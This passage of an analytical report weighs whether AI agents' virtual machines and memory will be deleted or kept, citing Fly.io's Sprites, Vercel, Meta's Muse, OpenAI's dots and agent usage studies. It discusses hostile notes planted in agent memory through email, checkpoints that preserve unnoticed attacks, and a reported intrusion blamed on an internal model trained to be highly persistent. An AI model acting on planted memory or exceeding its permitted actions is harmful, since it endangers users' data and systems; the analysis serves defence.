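GitHub's repair is harder to apply to agent memory for the same reason. Build systems can separate the jobs that read outsiders' material from the jobs that write to the cache, since few jobs need to do both. A personal assistant regularly reads outsiders' email, and much of what it should remember is in those emails. If sessions that read email could not write to memory, the assistant would learn very little. Ma and colleagues' zoned memory is closer to what an assistant needs, because the agent can save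 what it reads but a separate process decides what it may act on.

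## Adoption data and competitive pressure

Build machines stayed disposable partly because customers lost little when they were deleted. Companies that rent out machines for AI agents now argue that their customers lose much more when a machine is deleted, and some have begun keeping machines by default. Competition could therefore determine how long environments last before anyone has measured how much deleting them improves safety.

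### Fly.io's case against disposable sandboxes

The cloud-hosting company Fly.io sold disposable sandboxes for years, then declared them obsolete in the essay *Code And Let Live*. Fly.io published the essay on January 9, 2026, when it released Sprites, the persistent virtual machines it sells instead. *Fly's new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes* (Willison, 2026) attributes the essay to Kurt Mackey of Fly.io. Mackey admits he is trying to sell something, and Willison, who likes the product, discloses that Fly.io sponsors some of his work.

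Mackey first objects to repeated setup. He sees no reason for an agent to build a new computer for every change to a program when a developer doesn't. He says the industry is spending tens of millions of dollars on saving and restoring disposable sandboxes when it could keep the machine. In his demonstration, though, the new machine is ready in a second, and the slow step is installing a video program, which a snapshot taken before the task could include.

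His second complaint is about passing information between sessions. Because files in the sandbox don't persist, people rent storage and databases outside it, and agents leave each other "plan files" that look like prose but are often used as crude databases. The takeover experiment suggests that plan files work better for bug fixes than he implies, but they are poorly suited to storing thousands of records.

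Mackey also objects to time limits. He thinks providers design sandboxes for short runs, and that 99% of runs "probably" need less than 15 minutes, though he offers no data for that figure. He describes one longer job, in which an agent working on a documentation website had to build and test each example against a live service, one at a time.

The most distinctive argument for keeping the machine is that an agent can continue to maintain a program that runs there, reading its logs and fixing errors as users encounter them. Mackey had an agent write software to manage his children's devices, and he has run it on a Sprite for a month. Deleting that machine would take the software down. He could move the program to a separate server first, which would also protect it from the agent's later mistakes, but that is more work for something one family uses.

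The dangers Mackey discusses are accidents, such as deleting the wrong directory. A Sprite can return to an earlier checkpoint in about a second, which works very well for accidents. But a checkpoint taken after an unnoticed attack preserves its effects, as other post-task snapshots do.

Other companies have clearly moved the same way. According to *Everyone says computers now*, a later Fly.io post, the hosting company Vercel made persistence the default for its sandboxes in 2026, and E2B keeps paused sandboxes indefinitely. Vercel still deletes snapshots 30 days after their last use unless the customer changes the setting, and Modal's file snapshots also expire after 30 days by default. Time limits have become less of an obstacle too. Vercel and E2B stop a session after 24 hours on their professional plans, but the customer can resume it with a new 24-hour limit. Fly.io competes with all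 these companies, so its choice of what to compare is not neutral.

### How many people use agents that keep state

The largest published figures are for Muse. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts between September 8 and October 21, 2026, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. Mark Zuckerberg said that around 25% use it every day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. Cadena 3's *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios* specifies that this is 25% of the people who set Muse up, so Muse had about 2.5 million daily users. The research company Sensor Tower estimated 10.9 million downloads, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*.

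Dots started with a much smaller audience because the cheapest individual plan that included one cost $100 a month in September, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Dots AI Agents Were A $100 Feature*. On December 2, OpenAI began offering them on its $20 plan and in Europe, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers. That is roughly how many people could now try a dot, but none of these reports gives the number who have.

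OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has also grown quickly. Business Standard reports that Codex and ChatGPT Work (OpenAI's agent for office tasks) had more than 35 million weekly users in late September, up from about 5 million for Codex alone in June. The later figure includes a second product, so it doesn't show that Codex grew sevenfold. Most of these users may never have used a persistent environment, since Codex's cloud tasks start from a clean copy.

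OpenAI has also tested a "Persistent mode" for Codex. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), summarising a WIRED report, says the agent would keep working until the user put it to sleep and would create follow-up tasks for itself across sessions. OpenAI confirmed the tests in August but had no plans to launch it soon, according to Infobae's *OpenAI prepara una IA capaz de trabajar durante horas o días* (2026). "Persistent" here describes how long the agent works, and the reports don't say whether it would keep the same machine.

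These figures show that people want agents like Muse, but not whether they want persistence. Muse is free for most users, Meta can advertise it to billions of people, and the most common use is shopping. Someone who downloads it to find cheaper shoes may not know or care that it has its own virtual machine. A better test would be to offer the same agent with and without a persistent virtual machine and see which version people keep using. No company has published such a comparison.

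### How long agents work and what people reuse

Usage studies give a better idea of what deletion would interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works on each turn before it stops. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,265 sessions that 43 developers, including themselves, ran with Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex use for OpenAI, where most of them work.

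The last column of the table shows the length that only one case in 100 exceeded, or one in 1,000 for Anthropic's figure.

| What the study measured | Median | Long end |
|---|---|---|
| One turn in Claude Code (Anthropic) | 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes |
| One request in the TraceLab data (Zhu and colleagues) | 38 seconds | 44 minutes |
| One session in the TraceLab data, including waits for the user | 5.1 minutes | 206 hours |
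| All Codex turns in one day, per OpenAI employee (Johnston and colleagues) | 2.5 hours | 71 hours |

Mackey's guess of 15 minutes is plausible for a single turn in Claude Code, but the longest requests in TraceLab took nearly three times that. A session can also contain many requests. A total of 71 hours in one day is possible because some OpenAI employees run several agents at once and the study adds up the agents' time.

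With the 201-second setup from the earlier model, setup would take up 40% of the median TraceLab session. But sessions average about 40 minutes of active work, so setup would account for only about 8% of the total time across all sessions. Many users would therefore find deletion annoying even though it adds little to the total time agents run. They would also encounter the delay often, since Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic.

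The TraceLab sessions spent 92% of their time waiting for the user, though most waits were short, with a median of 1.4 minutes and nine in ten under 21 minutes. If a provider deleted each machine after one idle hour, fewer than one wait in ten would trigger a deletion, but exposure would fall considerably because machines would exist for an average of 1.8 hours per session instead of 8.2. The deletions would be most disruptive in the morning, when developers return to sessions from the day before.

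None of these studies reports how many people keep an environment between tasks. The nearest measure is the use of *skills*, which are reusable sets of instructions and scripts. Johnston and colleagues found that 5.4% of active Codex users used at least one skill in the week to March 1, 2026, and 26.6% in the week to June 11. Within OpenAI the share was 96%. The count includes skills that come with Codex, such as image generation, so it overstates how many people have saved their own procedures. Skills are also easy to keep when an environment is deleted, because they can be copied to any new machine.

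Johnston and colleagues also found that the first request in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work. People seem to ask for the main piece of work first and then for corrections. If the machine were deleted after each answer, every small correction would need a full setup. Waiting until the conversation ends to delete it would avoid most of that repeated setup.

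### How competition favours keeping state

Users can see the benefit of a kept environment every day, but they rarely see the risk. In the earlier example of 20 tasks, reuse saves about an hour, and at the invented compromise rate, 98% of runs have no exposed task. A customer who tried a persistent product and a disposable one for a month would almost certainly prefer the persistent one, even if the rare exposure was bad enough to make deletion the better policy. Customers in the other 2% might not notice the exposure, since the attacks on agent memory often left the user's task intact.

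Sellers naturally emphasise the benefits users can see. NDTV Profit describes dots as remembering earlier interactions so that users can continue without repeating instructions. Protection from attacks would be much harder to advertise, because users will never know about the attacks they avoided.

Rivals' choices add to the pressure. The Indian Express reports that people see dots as OpenAI's response to Muse, and lists similar agents from Microsoft, SpaceXAI and the startup Instinct. OpenAI launched dots three weeks after Muse. The Daily Upside later reported that ChatGPT downloads had fallen by 25% since Muse's release. The fall may have had other causes, but it would worry any company in OpenAI's position. About two months after launching dots, OpenAI cut the entry price by 80%. A company that made its agent forget everything each night would have to persuade customers that its rivals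 were taking a risk.

The same applies to companies that rent machines to developers. Vercel's customers can presumably still delete their sandboxes, but many people don't change default settings. If most providers keep machines by default, developers will have to remember to request deletion.

#### Switching costs

A *switching cost* is what a customer loses by moving to another product. With an always-on agent, the main loss is what it has learned, such as which airline the user prefers or how a manager likes reports laid out. This gives companies another reason to keep an agent's state, besides its usefulness to the customer. If the agent started every week with no memory, the user would lose very little by switching to a rival.

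Deleting a compromised agent causes much the same loss, and users can't remove a single memory from a dot instead. After a year of use, someone who only vaguely suspected that the dot had stored something harmful would probably keep the dot. The incentive to start over therefore weakens as the dot completes more tasks, any of which could have compromised it.

OpenAI's users would lose somewhat less than this suggests. Engadget reports that deleting a dot leaves the chats, files and memories that ChatGPT has saved separately. dpa-AFX says dots draw on earlier ChatGPT and Codex conversations, so a replacement could recover some of the old one's information. It could also recover a hostile note, if one had reached ChatGPT's memory. Users would therefore find it easier to start again with OpenAI than to move to Meta.

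Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's Muse will be more valuable when many people and businesses use it, and gave this as a reason for not charging everyone from the start, according to CNA. A large network of users would make Muse harder to leave, but Meta wouldn't have to keep any particular machine to maintain it. Most of what makes switching agents hard is also knowledge that could be stored as text outside the machine. Competition therefore gives companies a stronger motive to keep an agent's memory than to keep its environment.

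### What favours deletion

#### Idle cost and parallel work

Agents are idle most of the time, and idle machines cost money. Cloudflare gives the example of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time. On ordinary servers the operator would pay for 10,000 machines, but if the agents slept between events, only about 100 would be running at any moment. This is mainly a reason to stop idle machines, which can keep their files while stopped. Fly.io's Sprites go to sleep after 30 seconds without activity. Willison quotes Fly.io's estimate that an intensive four-hour coding session costs 46 cents, and calculates that using a Sprite's full capacity all month would cost $655. As long as sleeping machines are cheap to keep, cost alone won't lead companies to delete many environments.

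Meta may be under more pressure. Zuckerberg has said that Muse takes a lot of computing power and that he wants it to be more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to Asianet Newsable. The reports don't separate the cost of running the models from that of the virtual machines, so it isn't clear whether deleting idle machines would help much.

Parallel work is a better reason to delete environments. A developer who gives five agents five tasks usually wants five identical copies of the project, and a provider can make these from one pre-task snapshot. When the agents finish, the developer merges their code, which leaves all five copies out of date. Updating each one before its next task may take longer than starting five new copies.

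This matters most to heavy users. Johnston and colleagues found that 29% of OpenAI's own Codex users ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week to June 11, 2026. About two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time. If other companies start working as OpenAI does, demand for disposable copies should grow, although some developers will still want a persistent main workspace. Mackey says he uses dozens of Sprites, so people who run many machines don't always delete them.

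#### Recovery from mistakes

Willison argues that the safe way to let a coding agent act without asking permission is to put it in a sandbox, where the worst outcome is having to replace the sandbox. People can value this even if they never think about attackers, because agents break things by accident. He also suggests saving a checkpoint in Sprites, running untrusted code, and then returning to the checkpoint. A persistent product can thus provide most of the benefit of teardown, as long as the user remembers to roll back and chooses a checkpoint from before anything went wrong.

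According to *Everyone says computers now*, a Sprite can reach any internet address unless its owner restricts it. A malicious program on an unrestricted Sprite would have a machine that doesn't expire and could send data to any internet address.

#### Corporate buyers and liability

Some businesses have restricted Muse because of security concerns, CNA reports. Business Standard reports that several technology executives, including Alex Karp of the software company Palantir, want certainty that AI companies aren't retaining their data. OpenAI has responded with tools that check for safety risks without retaining business customers' data. These tools limit what OpenAI itself keeps, but they don't erase a dot's memory of what it has read. A company that pays for a dot to manage a project over several months presumably wants it to keep that memory.

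Corporate demand therefore creates pressure both to delete agents' environments and to keep them. The Indian Express reports that a company can give each specialist dot its own identity, credentials and access, and that OpenAI is working with Microsoft to add further controls. Buyers may accept these measures instead of deletion. dpa-AFX reports that dots are on by default for OpenAI's enterprise customers, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect most of them to object.

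A company that stores less data faces less liability if data leaks. On October 21, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a case stemming from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. The case shows how expensive old personal data can become, though it doesn't involve agents. But a company accused of harm caused by its agent will need records of what the agent did. Companies that fear liability are therefore more likely to delete working files and keep logs than to delete everything.

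#### Official rules

It is unclear whether any government or standards body limits how long an agent's environment may last. No such limit, or formal proposal for one, appears in the company documents, usage studies and news reports cited above. But few of these sources cover regulation, so the absence is weak evidence that no rule exists.

General privacy law applies to some of what an environment contains. The European Union's binding General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. Since December, this has mattered for dots used in the EU. But the regulation doesn't limit how long a virtual machine can be kept, and OpenAI could argue that a personal assistant needs its user's history for as long as the person uses it. Anyone writing a rule for this problem would also have to decide whether it covers agent memory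 as well as virtual machines.

### Three possible outcomes

#### Teardown disappears

Vercel's change of default and the early success of Muse are the best evidence that deletion is disappearing. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell always-on agents, still start cloud coding tasks from clean copies. If both still do in two or three years, after personal agents have become ordinary products, the prediction that deletion will disappear will look wrong.

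Teardown could also become less frequent without any change to the rule. If a provider deletes the machine when a task ends, and something like Codex's Persistent mode continues until the user puts it to sleep, the deletion may not happen for weeks. According to Assodigitale's *OpenAI testa la modalità «Persistent» per l'agente di coding Codex* (2026), the mode wouldn't widen what Codex may do, and changes outside the user's system would still need approval. OpenAI has reason to be careful with such a mode because, according to the same article, it blamed an earlier intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face mainly on an internal model that it had trained to be highly persistent and has since withdrawn. No provider publishes how old environments are when it deletes them, which one would need to know to tell whether teardown is becoming less frequent.

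#### Teardown survives for some kinds of work

Disposable machines suit work in which many copies start from the same point, strangers supply some of the code, or nobody needs the files afterwards. Automated builds are the clearest case, and some code repositories have begun running coding agents in them. *GHAgentCI* (2026) tracks these repositories and estimates that 20% drop the agents within three months and 44% within a year.

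That is moderately good retention for a new tool, but it doesn't show that users are content with deletion, because the study doesn't record why projects stopped. Some removals were group decisions. One company removed an agent's setup from 33 repositories together, and 32 related packages for the programming language R stopped on a single day.

The market in December 2026 is best described as split by type of work, with disposable machines for many cloud coding tasks and persistent ones for personal agents. That would change if the hosts of short, untrusted jobs made persistence the default and their customers left it on. Vercel is an early test because its customers run both kinds of work. If most of them turn persistence off for untrusted code, the split is probably stable.

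#### Machines go and memory stays

Alternatively, companies may routinely delete machines but keep the information agents have gathered. Claude Code's cloud sessions already work roughly like this, and the takeover experiment suggests that this approach makes agents only slightly less useful for bug fixes. The growth in skills is also consistent with this possibility, since people are saving procedures in a form that any machine can use.

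*Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes an agent that worked on one research code base for eight months. In the last two months, its sessions ended and restarted 90 times. The agent kept its knowledge between sessions in a searchable database of documents, transcripts and code history. The database needed regular maintenance, including checks that it was working and updates to outdated material, and the agent did much of this itself. This is a single project with no comparison, and the paper doesn't suggest that anyone deleted the machine between sessions.

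Muse and dots are evidence against this outcome, because both have a persistent computer as well as memory. If their users would be just as happy with memory and a fresh machine each day, Meta and OpenAI could save storage and reduce risk by switching. If they switched and users left, that would show that the machine itself matters, perhaps for its logins, half-finished files or running programs. Notes can't replace Mackey's household software, for example.

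Long-term memory may also be a less permanent feature of commercial assistants than it seems. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy study of AI assistants, excluded Meta AI and Perplexity because they dropped long-term memory during the study. The paper gives no reason for the removals, and Meta released Muse, which depends on memory, in the same year. If several more companies removed memory and kept their users, that would cast serious doubt on the idea that competition forces them to keep it.

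If companies do settle on deleting agents' machines and keeping their memory, they could also leave the agents with lasting authority, meaning credentials or permission to act that continue after the original request. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates lasting authority from lasting memory and argues that the two carry different kinds of risk. A scheduled agent may keep changing live systems after the policy behind its instructions has changed. Suppose an employee tells an agent to send a supplier the stock figures every Monday, and the company then drops the supplier. Even with a new machine each week, accurate notes and no attacker, the agent can keep sending the figures until someone withdraws its permission.
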